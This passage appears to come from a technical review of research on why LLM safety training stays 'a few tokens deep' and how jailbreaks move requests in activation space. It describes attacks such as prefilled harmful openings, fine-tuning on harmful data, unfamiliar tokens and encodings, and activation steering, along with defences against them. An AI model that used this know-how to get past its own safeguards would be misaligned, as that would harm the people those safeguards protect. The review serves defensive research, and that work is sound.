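The best-known measurements come from Qi, Panda and colleagues, in *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep*. They compared the pretrained versions of Llama 2 7B and Gemma 7B with the safety-trained chat versions. For each of 330 harmful requests, they had a jailbroken GPT-3.5 Turbo write a harmful answer $y$. At each position $k$ they gave both versions the request $x$ and the first $k-1$ tokens of the answer, and computed the KL divergence between the two predictions of the next token:

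$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(\pi_{\text{aligned}}(\cdot\mid x,y_{<k})\,\|\,\pi_{\text{base}}(\cdot\mid x,y_{<k})\big)$$

In both model families, the chat model's next-token predictions differed greatly from those of a model with no safety training for the first few tokens of a harmful answer. After that, the two models' predictions were nearly the same.

A model can pass ordinary safety tests if training changes only how its responses begin, because even a pretrained model without safety training tends to continue a refusal once it has started one. The pretrained Llama 2 gave harmful responses to 69 per cent of the test requests. Starting its response with "I apologize, but I cannot" lowered the rate to 2 per cent. For Gemma, the rate fell from 85 to 1 per cent. The safety-trained chat models started about 96 per cent of their responses with one of a few stock refusal phrases.

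Safety training that acts mainly on the first tokens is fragile. The probability of a harmful answer is the probability of its first token times the probability of the rest given that token. If training lowers the first factor from 0.5 to 0.001, the whole answer becomes 500 times rarer, even if the second factor stays at 1. But if someone else supplies the first token, only the second factor matters. When Qi and colleagues supplied the first five tokens of a harmful answer, the chat version of Llama 2 gave a harmful response 42 per cent of the time, rising to 57 per cent with 40 tokens. The models tested date from 2023 and early 2024, so the rates are weak evidence about current systems.

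Another experiment suggests that the safety of these models depended on the first tokens of their responses. Fine-tuning the Llama chat model on 100 harmful examples raised its rate of harmful responses from 1.5 to 89 per cent. The same fine-tuning raised the rate to only 4.6 per cent when the researchers added a penalty that kept the predictions for the first five tokens close to the original ones and left later tokens much freer to change.

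### Harm information and the harm horizon

Qi and colleagues attribute the pattern to training in which few examples start harmfully and then switch to a refusal, and in which reinforcement learning seldom samples a harmful opening once the model has learned to refuse. *Why Is RLHF Alignment Shallow?* (Young, 2026) formalizes the second point as a theorem.

Young analyses the RLHF objective with expected harm to minimise in place of a reward to maximise. Fix a prompt, and let $\mathrm{Harm}(y)$ be a score from 0 to 1 for a complete response. After $t$ tokens, the expected harm is

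$$h_t=\mathbb{E}\big[\mathrm{Harm}(y)\mid y_1,\dots,y_t\big]$$

where the model itself writes the rest. Before the model picks token $t$, the expected harm $h_{t-1}$ is already the average over all the tokens it might pick. A particular token can move the expected harm up or down from there. Young defines the harm information at position $t$ as the variance of this movement, averaged over the responses the model might have written so far:

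$$I_t=\mathbb{E}\big[\mathrm{Var}(h_t\mid y_{<t})\big]$$

The harm information $I_t$ at all positions adds up to the total variance of harm across the model's responses. When $I_t$ is large, the choice of token at position $t$ strongly affects whether the response will be harmful.

The next step sorts the policy gradient, the quantity that reinforcement learning estimates from samples, by position:

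$$\nabla\,\mathbb{E}[\mathrm{Harm}]=\sum_t \mathbb{E}_{y_{<t}}\Big[\mathrm{Cov}\big(h_t,\;\nabla\log\pi(y_t\mid y_{<t})\big)\Big]$$

Each term in the gradient is a covariance between $h_t$, the expected harm after a token, and the change in weights that would make that token more likely. If every token the model might pick at some position leads to the same expected harm, $h_t$ is constant there. The covariance of a constant with anything is zero, so that position contributes nothing to the gradient.

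A covariance can never exceed the product of the two standard deviations. If $G_t$ is the contribution of position $t$ to the gradient, it follows that

$$\|G_t\|\le\sqrt{F\,I_t}$$

where $F$ is an upper limit on how sensitive the log-probabilities are to the weights. The limit on the gradient therefore shrinks with the square root of the harm information.

Suppose the first token determines whether the response is harmful. With probability $p$ the model begins to comply and the response is harmful, and otherwise it refuses. Then $h_1$ is either 1 or 0, so $I_1=p(1-p)$, and the harm information at every later position is zero. When compliance drops from 50 per cent to 1 per cent, $I_1$ falls from 0.25 to 0.0099, and the bound falls to about a fifth of its earlier value. The gradient can fall faster than the bound. If a single score controls the choice between complying and refusing, the gradient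 with respect to that score is exactly $p(1-p)$, which falls by a factor of 25 over the same drop in compliance.

Young uses the term "harm horizon" for the last position in a response that can still affect harm. Beyond it, the harm information is zero, so the gradient is also zero and more training of the same kind would not help. On this account, shallow alignment is the best solution to the training objective rather than a failure to optimise it.

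Training the opening of a response removes most of the signal for training later tokens, even when harm depends more on those tokens. Suppose the model complies half the time, and half of the responses that begin with compliance turn out harmless because of a choice at token 20. The harm information is then 0.0625 at the first token and 0.125 at token 20. If training lowers the chance of compliance to 1 per cent, the harm information at token 20 falls to 0.0025, a fiftieth of its earlier value. Token 20 matters as much as before in any response that begins with compliance, but the model now writes very few of them, and $I_t$ is an average over the responses the model writes.

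### How far the theorem applies

The zero-gradient result holds only if the early tokens completely determine harm. Because a language model gives every possible continuation some probability, this condition is strictly met only if the harm score ignores everything after the horizon. No sensible score ignores those later tokens, since a response can begin with a refusal and end with harmful instructions. For real models, the square-root bound is the more useful result, and it implies that the training signal at late positions is weak but not zero.

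The analysis also considers only one prompt at a time. Young notes that different prompts have different profiles of harm information across the response. If the prompt asks for a long story, for example, the harmful detail might not be decided until the final page. The theorem gives no rule for combining these profiles across a dataset. Young also notes that a model could be deeply aligned on its training prompts but shallowly aligned on new ones.

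Young applies the framework to both RLHF and DPO, but it fits DPO less well because the derivation assumes that the model samples its own responses. The DPO gradient instead includes a term for every token of the rejected responses in the dataset, whether or not the harm was already clear by that point.

Shared weights further complicate the theorem because they can make the KL divergence beyond the horizon greater than zero, as Young shows in an appendix. Young also proves there that the change beyond the horizon is uncorrelated with expected harm, and therefore predicts that a safety-trained model deep in a harmful answer will differ from its pretrained version but be no more likely to return to a refusal.

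The proof of this second result provides little information about shared weights. Beyond the horizon, expected harm is constant by assumption, so it has zero covariance with any change, including a large rise in the probability of refusing. Young proposes to test whether training the opening also teaches a model to stop halfway by measuring both the divergence and the probability of recovery at many positions.

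*Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment* (Kumar, Smith and Yadav, 2026) used ordinary DPO on pairs of safe and unsafe responses to train versions of three chat models that had lost their built-in refusals. When given the start of a harmful answer, Llama 3 8B responded harmfully 88 per cent of the time before training and 42 per cent afterwards. The rate fell from 89 to 60 per cent for Qwen3 8B and from 82 to 34 per cent for Yi-1.5 9B. The models had gained some ability to recover, which seems to conflict with the strict prediction unless the supplied openings were too short to reach the horizon. This suggests that standard training reaches later positions but leaves large gaps there.

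### Two other explanations

*When Autoregressive Consistency Hurts Safety Alignment* (Lyu, Cai et al., 2026) offers an explanation for why supervised fine-tuning and DPO act mainly on the first tokens of a response. The paper uses "autoregressive consistency" to mean a model's tendency to continue a response in the way it began. In the formal version, the pretrained model gives each next token of a training response a probability above $1-\epsilon$ after some position $t_c$.

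A model learns little from a token that it already predicts with high probability. In supervised training, the push on the score of the correct token has size $1-p$, where $p$ is the probability the model gives it. If the first word of a refusal has a probability of 2 per cent, the push is 0.98. If a later word has a probability of 99 per cent, as the word after "I cannot fulfill your" might, the push is 0.01. The same factor appears in DPO for both the preferred and the rejected response, so a harmful continuation with a very high probability gets only a small push downwards, even though such continuations are what most needs to change in safety training.

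Lyu and colleagues prove that the gradient of the next-token probabilities beyond $t_c$ is smaller than $C\sqrt{2\epsilon}$, where $C$ bounds how sensitive the model's scores are to its weights. They then show that late predictions stay close to the pretrained model's during gradient descent. This result requires a learning rate that shrinks as the number of steps grows, which limits how far the weights can move in total. They also assume that this much movement is enough to align the early tokens.

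Their measurements support the idea only loosely. They gave Llama 2 7B and Llama 3.1 8B 256 harmful requests, each with a refusal and a harmful response. For both kinds of response, the probability of the next token rose sharply after the first few positions, then levelled off at roughly 0.5 rather than near 1. With $\epsilon=0.5$ the bound becomes $C$, which is no stricter than the limit for any next-token prediction. By the simpler rule, the push on a late token would be about half the push on an unexpected first token, and a response has many more late tokens than early ones. The average could hide a mix of near-certain tokens and uncertain ones. Refusals also tend to open with the same few words, so the early pushes agree across the dataset and add up. The later pushes vary with the request. This difference could explain much of the concentration even without near-certain predictions.

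*Rethinking Deep Alignment Through the Lens of Incomplete Safety Learning* (Bach, Nguyen et al., 2026) instead attributes shallow alignment to the structure of the model. It argues that late tokens depend on a longer context, which dilutes their gradients, while early tokens influence all later predictions and so receive gradient from many terms of the loss. This would apply to any fine-tuning, not only safety training. The paper reports that in harmful contexts, the KL divergence between the aligned and pretrained versions of Llama 3.1 8B fell from about 1.8 at the start of the response to about 0.5 some 20 tokens in.

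To find where learning is incomplete, they count "base-favoured" tokens, those to which the pretrained model gives a higher probability than the aligned one. At the first positions, they found about 45 such tokens in harmful contexts and 30 in harmless ones. From the fifteenth position on, the counts were about 35 and 25. This is an odd measure of incomplete learning because probabilities must add up to one, so any training that makes some tokens more likely makes others base-favoured. The count would also include a harmful word that training had successfully suppressed. The most common base-favoured tokens were an end-of-text marker, punctuation and formatting.

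While Llama 3.1 8B was generating a response, Bach and colleagues lowered the scores of base-favoured tokens in proportion to the gap between the two models. This pushed the predictions further in the direction training had already moved them. After a harmful opening of four tokens, the rate of harmful responses fell from 47.5 to 0.2 per cent, while most scores on general tests moved by only a point or two. The changes that training had made after those four tokens must therefore have pointed towards safety but been too small to take effect. This does not refute Young's prediction, because four tokens may not be past the harm horizon, but it suggests that small late changes can matter for safety.

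They also built the penalty into training. An earlier version of the paper, *Rethinking Deep Alignment Through The Lens Of Incomplete Learning* (2025), reports that the rate of harmful responses after longer harmful openings fell from 90 to 15 per cent for Llama 3.1 8B and from 96 to 16 per cent for Qwen3 8B, but only from 86 to 44 per cent for Qwen2.5 7B.

On all three accounts, ordinary safety training gives late positions a weak signal, and a model won't learn to abandon a harmful answer just by practising refusals from the start. The accounts differ on the cause, so they lead to different predictions for prompts where the harmful content always comes in the last paragraph of the response and depends on a choice the model makes there. Young's theory predicts a strong signal at that choice if the model often reaches it. Lyu and colleagues would also expect a strong signal if the model is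 unsure which option to take. If gradients weaken at later positions, as Bach and colleagues argue, the signal should be weak in either case.

### Training the model to turn back

When a model continues a harmful response instead of switching to a refusal, it seems to have the information that the response is harmful, but its next-token predictions may make little use of it. *Any-Depth Alignment* (2025) inserted the tokens that normally open the assistant's turn into the middle of a response and examined the activations there. These activations separated harmful from harmless responses increasingly clearly as the response grew longer, while the activations at ordinary response tokens did so much less clearly.

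The most direct remedy is to train the model on examples of refusing after a harmful answer has begun. Qi and colleagues built 256 such examples, each with a harmful request, the start of a harmful answer and then an abrupt refusal. They left out the harmful start in half of the cases and used 1 to 100 tokens of it in the rest. They mixed these examples with harmless instructions, answered by the original model, to preserve its usual behaviour. After this training, Llama 2's rate of harmful responses fell from 42 to 3 per cent when it was given the first five tokens of a harmful answer, and from 57 to 4.5 per cent when it was given the first 40. The KL divergence at later positions rose substantially. As the researchers point out, KL divergence measures only the size of a change, and the evidence for safety comes from the responses.

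The training helped against machine-optimised text added to the request as well as against supplied openings. The success rate of these added-text attacks fell from 36.5 to 18.4 per cent on one set of requests and from 65.6 to 19.0 per cent on another. However, the model was still vulnerable to fine-tuning on harmful data. In tests by Klerings and colleagues, training on refusals that follow partly harmful answers did little to protect against requests in unfamiliar grammatical forms.

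Lyu and colleagues tested whether a model that can recover from a harmful opening can also recover from harm that starts later. They inserted a short harmful passage into a response that had begun as a refusal, then let the model continue. The chat versions of Llama 2 7B and Gemma 2 9B gave harmful responses more than 75 per cent of the time. A long, proper refusal before the passage did not prevent this. The researchers then trained Llama 2 further in different ways, using 50-token harmful passages where the training called for them. The table shows the percentage of harmful responses.

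| Further training | Harmful opening, 25 tokens | Harmful opening, 100 tokens | Harmful passage inside a refusal, 25 tokens | Harmful passage inside a refusal, 100 tokens |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Ordinary refusals | 75 | 84 | 77 | 86 |
| Refusals after a harmful opening | 4 | 21 | 18 | 34 |
| Refusals after a harmful passage inside a refusal | 7 | 21 | 3 | 6 |

Training on more examples of ordinary refusals left the model highly vulnerable, as all three explanations would predict. Lyu and colleagues emphasise that training on harmful openings transferred poorly to harmful passages inside a refusal. But it cut the rate from 77 to 18 per cent for 25-token passages at positions it had never covered, so it taught the model something more general than how to respond to a harmful opening. Training on passages inside refusals gave better coverage, partly because the method chose, from 32 candidate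 positions, the one where the model was most likely to continue the harmful text. In both cases the protection weakened as the harmful text grew longer, most clearly for harmful openings.

Young proposes to put recovery into the objective itself. The new term samples harmful beginnings from a separate source, so it doesn't depend on the model writing them, and penalises the model at each position for a low probability of "recovery tokens" such as "Sorry". Beyond the harm horizon, if $p_0$ is the pretrained model's probability of such a token, the ideal probability $p^*$ satisfies

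$$\log\frac{p^*}{1-p^*}=\log\frac{p_0}{1-p_0}+\mu\,\gamma^{\,t-1}$$

where $\mu$ is the strength of the penalty and $\gamma$, at most 1, makes it fade with position. With $\mu=5$ and no fading, a probability of 1 per cent rises to 60 per cent at every position. With $\gamma=0.95$ it rises only to about 1.5 per cent at token 50. If the pretrained model gives recovery tokens a probability of one in a million, even reaching 50 per cent takes a penalty of about 14, and a penalty that strong also moves the model far from its pretrained predictions.

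This proposal is theoretical and has not been tested experimentally, though it helps explain why recovery examples work. A practical version would need a better test of recovery than a list of words, because a model could raise the probability of "I", one of Young's examples, without refusing anything. Young also notes that stopping in the middle can be worse than finishing with the proper context.

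### A stronger push at every position

Kumar and colleagues found that DPO can act more strongly on late tokens without any recovery examples. Their method orders the training pairs from easy to hard. A pair counts as easy if the starting model's own response resembles the safe response more than the unsafe one. Training has three stages of increasing difficulty, with harder pairs added gradually within each. After each stage, the current model becomes the new reference model.

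They measured how much training had suppressed each token of 200 unsafe responses:

$$\delta(t)=\log\pi_{\text{start}}(y_t\mid x,y_{<t})-\log\pi_{\text{trained}}(y_t\mid x,y_{<t})$$

Standard DPO had a considerable effect well past the opening of a response, though a smaller one than the staged curriculum. At positions 20 to 100, mean suppression across the three models was 3.3 after standard DPO and 9.0 after the curriculum. If these are natural logarithms, standard DPO typically made an unsafe token about 27 times less likely, and the curriculum about 8,000 times.

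The curriculum increased suppression throughout the response. Total suppression roughly tripled, while suppression at positions 20 to 100 rose by a factor of 2.7, so the late positions did not gain a larger share. The change of reference model probably explains some of this. The DPO loss flattens once the gap between the two responses, measured relative to the reference model, is large. A new reference resets this gap to zero, so training starts widening it again.

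The models also behaved more safely after a harmful opening. Averaged over the three models, 45 per cent of responses were harmful after standard DPO and 23 per cent after the full curriculum. Each part of the curriculum also lowered the rate when used alone, to 35 per cent when the reference model changed between stages and 33 per cent when harder pairs were added gradually, so both parts seem to help. The method kept refusals of harmless requests near zero.

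The curriculum also helped with scarce categories of harm, those that each made up less than 5 per cent of the training prompts. It lowered their rate of harmful responses from 29.7 to 7.5 per cent, compared with 16.5 to 4.4 per cent for the common categories. Kumar and colleagues stress that the scarce categories improved by more percentage points. But both rates fell by about three quarters, so the curriculum seems to have helped both groups equally in proportion, and the ratio between their rates stayed about the same.

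### Deciding before answering

If the start of a response largely determines the rest, developers can make better use of it. In *ShallowDefend*, Ma, Liu and colleagues (2026) trained models to begin every response with a short assessment of the user's intent and an explicit decision to comply or refuse, before giving the reply. They used reinforcement learning on conversations in which a harmful request emerges over several turns. In one version, the reward depended only on whether the decision matched the known nature of the conversation and whether a reply followed.

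Training changed the model's predictions throughout the assessment, most strongly near the decision. The KL divergence from the same model before training, given the same instructions, then declined over the reply. In Young's terms, most of the harm information should be at the decision. The effect is still concentrated in a short stretch, but the model can now use the text before the decision to infer what the user wants.

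With this reward, the average share of safe responses on five sets of multi-turn conversations rose from 60 to 90 per cent for Llama 3.1 8B and from 46 to 93 per cent for Qwen3 8B. Instructing the models to use the format, without training them, raised the shares to only 66 and 72 per cent. The decision step mattered more than the assessment. When the researchers removed the decision step, safety fell on every set, and on attacks written by people the model did worse than the original model, which had no defence.

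Both models also refused more harmless requests. On XSTest, a set of harmless prompts that resemble harmful ones, the refusal rate rose from 10 to 20 per cent for Llama and from 7 to 26 per cent for Qwen. On a second set of this kind, both models refused more than half of the prompts. Some of the gain in safety may therefore come from a general tendency to refuse.

The decision also gives attackers a new target. By overwriting it, Ma and colleagues could make the reply safer or less safe, although training made the reply itself more resistant. Their tests used fixed attack scripts, so they don't show how well the method would work against an attacker who adapts to it.

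## Where familiar and disguised harmful requests land inside the model

A model computes the first token of its response from the activations at the end of the prompt. If safety training mainly affects this token, a disguised harmful request succeeds when those activations don't lead to a refusal. The activations might resemble those of harmless requests, which would mean the model has misclassified the request. They might also be unlike any produced by the safety data, in a region the training may never have reached.

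### An artificial language with known safety data

These cases are hard to tell apart in a commercial model because outsiders rarely know what its safety data contained. In *What Makes and Breaks Safety Fine-tuning?*, Jain, Lubana and colleagues avoided this problem by training small models on an artificial language, so they knew every kind of example the models had seen.

The paper treats a request as an operator applied to an operand. In "design a bomb", the operator is "design" and the operand is "bomb". Neither is harmful alone, since people can safely ask for the design of a bicycle or the history of bombs. In the artificial language, the operators are twelve task tokens, each standing for a fixed one-to-one substitution of symbols. The operand is a string of 15 to 25 symbols from a random grammar. Each input contains two task tokens, and the correct answer applies both substitutions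 to the string.

Safety training uses ten of the task tokens. With one type of string, eight of them count as safe and two as unsafe, and with the other type these numbers are reversed. Six tokens change status with the string type, so the model has to use both the token and the string type to distinguish safe inputs from unsafe ones. It should refuse an unsafe input by printing a "null" symbol in every position.

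The other two task tokens never appear in the safety data, but the model learns to use them in earlier training. Each performs the same substitution as one of the ten. A held-out token is thus like a language or encoding that the model understands but that its safety data doesn't include.

The models had six layers and about 3 million parameters. The researchers compared supervised fine-tuning, DPO and unlearning, each at two learning rates. Unlearning trains on the preferred response and directly lowers the probability of the rejected one.

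### What safety training changed

The researchers averaged the feed-forward activations of safe inputs to get a centre $\mu_S$, and did the same for unsafe inputs to get $\mu_U$. They then scored each input by the difference between its distances to the two centres:

$$\tau(x)=\|a(x)-\mu_U\|-\|a(x)-\mu_S\|$$

The score is positive when an activation is closer to the safe centre. After safety training, safe and unsafe inputs formed separate clusters, most clearly in the deeper layers. The gap was wider after DPO or unlearning than after supervised fine-tuning, and wider at the higher learning rate.

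To find out what drives them apart, Jain and colleagues subtracted the old feed-forward weights from the new ones. The difference $\Delta W$ acts on an activation $a$ as a sum of simple terms:

$$\Delta W a=\sum_i \sigma_i\,u_i\,(v_i\cdot a)$$

Each term takes the activation's component along an input direction $v_i$, scales it by $\sigma_i$, and adds the result along an output direction $u_i$. The outer-product updates of gradient descent sum to a matrix of this form.

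The output directions $u_i$ lay mostly in the left null space of the old weights, the set of output directions at right angles to everything those weights can produce. This is partly expected, because the matrix turns 192 numbers into 768. Its outputs fill at most 192 of the 768 dimensions, so a random direction would already have about 87 per cent of its length outside them. The better evidence is that the baseline, ordinary instruction training, produced much less of this pattern. The pattern also appeared in the next matrix, which maps the 768 numbers back to 192 and so has far fewer unused output dimensions.

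On the input side, $v_i\cdot a$ was large for unsafe inputs and close to zero for safe ones. Safety training therefore added a mechanism that barely affects safe inputs but gives unsafe ones a signal the old weights could hardly produce.

The researchers tested this by setting the weights to $W+\alpha\,\Delta W$, where $W$ is the matrix before fine-tuning and $\Delta W$ is the change made by fine-tuning. As they raised $\alpha$ from 0 to 1 and beyond, the clusters moved further apart. After supervised fine-tuning, values above 1 also made the model more resistant to jailbreaks, with little loss on safe inputs. The supervised update must therefore have already pushed some jailbreaks towards refusal, but too weakly to make the model refuse them (weak reach without strong reach). Values above 1 gave no such gain after DPO or unlearning.

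Training also changed the shape of the unsafe cluster, so that familiar unsafe inputs differed from one another mainly along one direction. In the last layer after DPO, that direction accounted for about 62 per cent of the cluster's total variance (the nuclear norm of its covariance matrix), compared with 12 per cent for the top direction in the safe cluster.

The model's top output score also became less sensitive to small changes in unsafe inputs and more sensitive to small changes in safe ones. This should make it harder to undo a refusal by slightly changing a familiar unsafe input, but it does not guarantee a refusal when an unsafe input differs more from the safety data.

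### Inputs that do not trigger the change

Jain and colleagues built three kinds of jailbreak. The first combines a safe task token with an unsafe one. The second uses a string that mixes safe and unsafe parts. The third replaces one of the two task tokens with a held-out token. The table gives the model's percentage accuracy at refusing ordinary unsafe inputs and at following the instructions in each kind of unsafe input.

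| Training | Learning rate | Ordinary unsafe, refusal | Ordinary unsafe, instructions | Mixed tasks, instructions | Mixed string, instructions | Held-out token, instructions |
|---|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Unlearning | Higher | 99.9 | 5.0 | 27.1 | 98.3 | 98.5 |
| Unlearning | Lower | 99.9 | 31.2 | 51.2 | 95.2 | 92.3 |
| DPO | Higher | 99.6 | 11.8 | 31.5 | 97.2 | 96.1 |
| DPO | Lower | 100.0 | 40.7 | 56.1 | 93.5 | 93.6 |
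| Supervised | Higher | 99.8 | 51.6 | 88.1 | 100.0 | 100.0 |
| Supervised | Lower | 100.0 | 72.8 | 92.5 | 100.0 | 100.0 |

The two scores for ordinary unsafe inputs are separate accuracies and do not add up to 100. Both could be high if each test supplied the earlier tokens of the answer it measured. This is a guess, but it would make the result another case of shallow alignment. Either way, the fair baseline for a jailbreak is the model's accuracy at carrying out ordinary unsafe instructions. Against that baseline, held-out tokens made a very large difference after DPO or unlearning and a smaller one after supervised fine-tuning, where the baseline was already high.

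After training with any of the three methods, the models refused almost all familiar unsafe inputs, but they still carried out 92 to 100 per cent of the instructions when a held-out token was used. Refusal evidently did not transfer from one token to another even though the models had learned that both do the same job.

The successful jailbreaks may have worked because they produced activations much like those of safe inputs, and $\Delta W$ hardly affected those activations. The most effective kinds of jailbreak produced the activations closest to the safe cluster. Attacks that instead added optimised vectors to the input moved the activations steadily closer to this cluster as the number of vectors rose from one to ten.

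The analysis included only successful attacks, which could exaggerate the resemblance. This matters for mixed tasks, where most attempts failed after DPO at the higher learning rate, but hardly matters for held-out tokens, where nearly all attempts succeeded.

Held-out tokens may affect the model because they are unfamiliar, and not only because it treats them as safe. After DPO at the higher rate, inputs with a familiar safe token and an unsafe one scored 31.5 per cent, while inputs with a held-out token scored 96.1 per cent. If the model treated the held-out token as just another safe token, and the token beside it was unsafe, the scores should be similar. The comparison is rough because the two sets of inputs may differ in other ways.

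The near-total failure is probably also more extreme than it would be in natural language. A held-out token shares only its function with its twin, while a translated or reworded request shares many features with the original. For example, Klerings and colleagues found partial transfer between grammatical forms.

Jain and colleagues repeated some of the analysis on larger models, using 500 safe and 500 unsafe prompts such as "write a story" and "steal money". Safe and unsafe prompts formed separate clusters in the chat versions of both Llama 2 7B and Llama 3 8B. The researchers checked the null-space pattern only on Llama 2, where they also found that the space of unsafe activations had rotated further from its original position than the space of safe ones. Meta never released a version of Llama 2 with only instruction training, so the researchers had to compare the chat model with the pretrained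 one. The difference therefore combines the effects of safety training with those of the chat model's other fine-tuning. They measured jailbreak activations only in the small artificial models.

### A boundary around harmful requests

In *Shaping the Safety Boundaries*, Gao, Geng and colleagues (2024) found that real jailbreaks land somewhere else. They examined the activation of the last prompt token at each layer of Vicuna-7B, an early chat model based on Llama, using 20,000 harmless prompts, 8,556 harmful ones and 3,951 jailbreaks made with seven methods.

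They argue that harmful prompts occupy a closed region, and that a jailbreak works by moving the activation out of it. To measure this, they drew a ball around the centre $c$ of the harmful activations, with a radius $R$ that covered 80 per cent of them. They then computed the share of jailbreak activations that fell inside:

$$\rho=\frac{\big|\{a\in A:\|a-c\|\le R\}\big|}{|A|}$$

where $A$ is the set of jailbreak activations. The share was below 0.4, half of what it was for plain harmful prompts. This is good evidence that the jailbreaks had moved, but it leaves open where they went. An activation outside the ball could lie among harmless prompts or far from everything. In two-dimensional projections of the activations, the jailbreaks formed regions of their own with little overlap.

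Gao and colleagues also moved the activations of harmful prompts in random directions. Without a shift, Vicuna refused more than 99 per cent of the prompts. As the shift grew, refusals fell slowly at first and then sharply, which suggests that the safe region has a boundary. The drop came at larger distances in deeper layers, so the researchers conclude that the region widens with depth. However, activations tend to get longer in deeper layers, so a shift of the same size is a smaller relative change there. The researchers counted a response as a refusal only if it contained a stock refusal phrase. One shift of 100 units made the model start a slide presentation, so some of the drop could come from disrupted text rather than a failure to recognise harm.

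Their attempt to push jailbreaks back inside is more informative. In a few layers of the model, they compressed unusually large or small activation coordinates towards the average for harmful prompts, which moved every type of jailbreak entirely inside the ball. Vicuna's refusals rose from 5 to 98 per cent for one attack that adds optimised text to the request, but only from 2.5 to 21 per cent for another that evolves readable prompts. The ball seems to capture something that matters for refusal, but being inside it isn't enough to make the model refuse.

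The study also shows that small samples can easily mislead. Earlier researchers projected about 60 to 100 activations of each type into two dimensions and found the jailbreaks among harmless prompts, or between harmless and harmful ones. Gao and colleagues repeated three of these analyses with more data. Their results undermined the earlier conclusions but also differed from each other. In one analysis, half of the jailbreaks lay with harmful prompts. In another, the jailbreaks lay apart from both groups, and in the third they clustered on the harmful side.

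*TERM* (2026) similarly shows families of jailbreaks spread over several regions in projections of the twelfth layer of Llama 3.1 8B. Some of these regions overlap with harmless prompts. The paper presents the plots only as qualitative evidence, since a projection can distort distances.

### Whether jailbreaks share a mechanism

Jailbreaks can be scattered and still have the same effect on the part of the activation that matters for refusal. In *Understanding Jailbreak Success*, Ball, Kreuter and Panickssery (2026) looked for such an effect in seven chat models, using 352 harmful requests and 26 types of jailbreak. For each type that worked, they subtracted the plain request's activation in a middle layer from that of its disguised version, then averaged the differences over many requests. The resulting "jailbreak vector" is the typical shift that the disguise causes in that layer.

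In the four models that were easiest to jailbreak, the vectors for different jailbreak types had average cosine similarities of 0.49 to 0.66. If each vector is the sum of a shared part and a part of its own, and the separate parts are at right angles, the shared part makes up about half to two thirds of the vector's squared length. Vectors for happiness and for translation into Italian, which did not work as a jailbreak, were much less similar to the others. The shared part could still reflect features common to many jailbreaks, such as long prompts with extra instructions.

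Interventions show that where a request lands inside the model affects how the model behaves. Researchers reran successful jailbreaks while subtracting a vector from the model's activations, often one derived from a different type of jailbreak. In all seven models, this cut the average success rate from 100 per cent to at most 18 per cent. Subtracting random vectors of the same length left it at 57 to 85 per cent.

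Ball and colleagues then tested whether the shared effect was to make the model represent requests as less harmful. They found a harmfulness direction by comparing harmful requests with harmless rewrites. Successful jailbreaks clearly lowered activation along this direction in most models. When the researchers removed the direction from the jailbreak vectors, subtracting those vectors prevented far fewer jailbreaks in two models. The jailbreak success rate after subtraction rose from 2 to 48 per cent in Vicuna 13B and from 0 to 58 per cent in Llama 2 13B, but only from 5 to 7 per cent in MPT 7B.

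Weakening the perception of harm is central to how jailbreaks work in most of these models, but it does not fully explain their success. The jailbreaks that weakened this perception most were not the most successful, and one role-play jailbreak weakened it only modestly in Qwen1.5 14B yet succeeded about 96 per cent of the time. The vectors also remained similar to one another after the harmfulness direction was removed. The researchers acknowledge that one direction may not capture everything a model represents about harm.

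The best evidence against a shared mechanism comes from *What Features in Prompts Jailbreak LLMs?* (Kirch, Weisser and colleagues, 2024). The researchers collected 10,800 jailbreak attempts of 35 types and trained probes on the activations of five models to predict which attempts would succeed. On types of attack the probes had been trained on, they were right at least 70 per cent of the time, and over 80 per cent in three of the models. The researchers then trained new probes on nine of the ten most successful types and tested them on the tenth. Average accuracy was usually below 70 per cent, and many probes did worse than chance. The probes transferred better in a Mistral model with less safety training.

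These findings are compatible because the two studies addressed different questions. Ball and colleagues measured how a disguise changes the model's representation of a request on average, whereas Kirch and colleagues tried to separate successful attempts from failed ones. If nearly every disguise lowers the model's perception of harm, that drop does little to predict which attempts succeed, and a probe has to use details that vary by type of jailbreak. Different jailbreaks may therefore weaken the same signal but depend on different additional features to succeed.

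The shared effect also fits the artificial models. If a safety update responds mainly to a few input directions, such as one for harmfulness, then anything that lowers the activation along those directions can avoid the update, almost regardless of the activation's other components.

### How the accounts could fit together

If unusual wording moves a harmful request's activation far outside the harmful region in an early layer, its activation in a later layer may have almost no component along the directions $v_i$ to which the safety update responds. $\Delta Wa$ is then close to zero, so the later layer computes nearly what it would have with its old weights. The update also has little effect on safe inputs, because training optimized it to leave them nearly unchanged. Neither input receives the shift that moves familiar unsafe inputs into their own cluster, so the unusual request can look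 much like a safe one in later layers.

On this account, a jailbreak falls outside the harmful region in an early layer and, as a result, lands close to the safe cluster in a later one. Jain and colleagues found the clearest clusters in the deepest layers of their models, while Gao and colleagues saw the strongest shifts in the early and middle layers of Vicuna. In their projections, jailbreaks were widely scattered in early layers and closer to harmless prompts in the middle ones, as this account would predict.

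The deepest layers fit this pattern less well, because the jailbreaks partly overlapped with the harmful region again there. Some successful jailbreaks may therefore not end up represented as safe.

A model may also recognise harm without refusing. *HARC* (2026) found that the directions for harmfulness and refusal diverge most in the late layers of Llama 3.1 8B. An activation there could have a large harmfulness component and still lack the component that leads to a refusal. *Understanding and Defending VLM Jailbreaks via Jailbreak-Related Representation Shift* (2026) found that jailbreaks in LLaVA-1.5-7B, which accepts images as well as text, form a third region, separate from both harmless and refused inputs. The jailbreaks fell on the harmful side along the main direction of variation, but the model still answered them.

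Where a jailbreak lands also depends on which token's activations are measured. In *TrajGuard*, Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026) built a harmless and a harmful reference region from ordinary instructions, then followed the activations as models answered jailbreak prompts. At the end of the prompt, the activations often overlapped with the harmless region, and they drifted towards the harmful one as the model wrote its answer. The change came after more than 37 tokens in Llama 2 7B and almost at once in Vicuna-7B. Two studies could therefore place the same jailbreak in different regions because one measured the prompt and the other the response.

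### Telling a safe-looking input from an unfamiliar one

The score $\tau$ cannot separate these cases because it uses only the difference between two distances. On a line with the safe centre at 0 and the unsafe centre at 10, a typical safe input with an activation at 0 scores $10-0=10$. An activation at −50 is far from everything in the safety data, but it also scores $60-50=10$. Liu and colleagues also measure risk as a difference between two distances, so their measure has the same limitation.

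A better test keeps both distances. *AdaptiveGuard* (2025), which describes a filter that screens prompts for a language model, uses the Mahalanobis distance:

$$d_c(x)=\sqrt{(f(x)-\mu_c)^\top\,\Sigma^{-1}\,(f(x)-\mu_c)}$$

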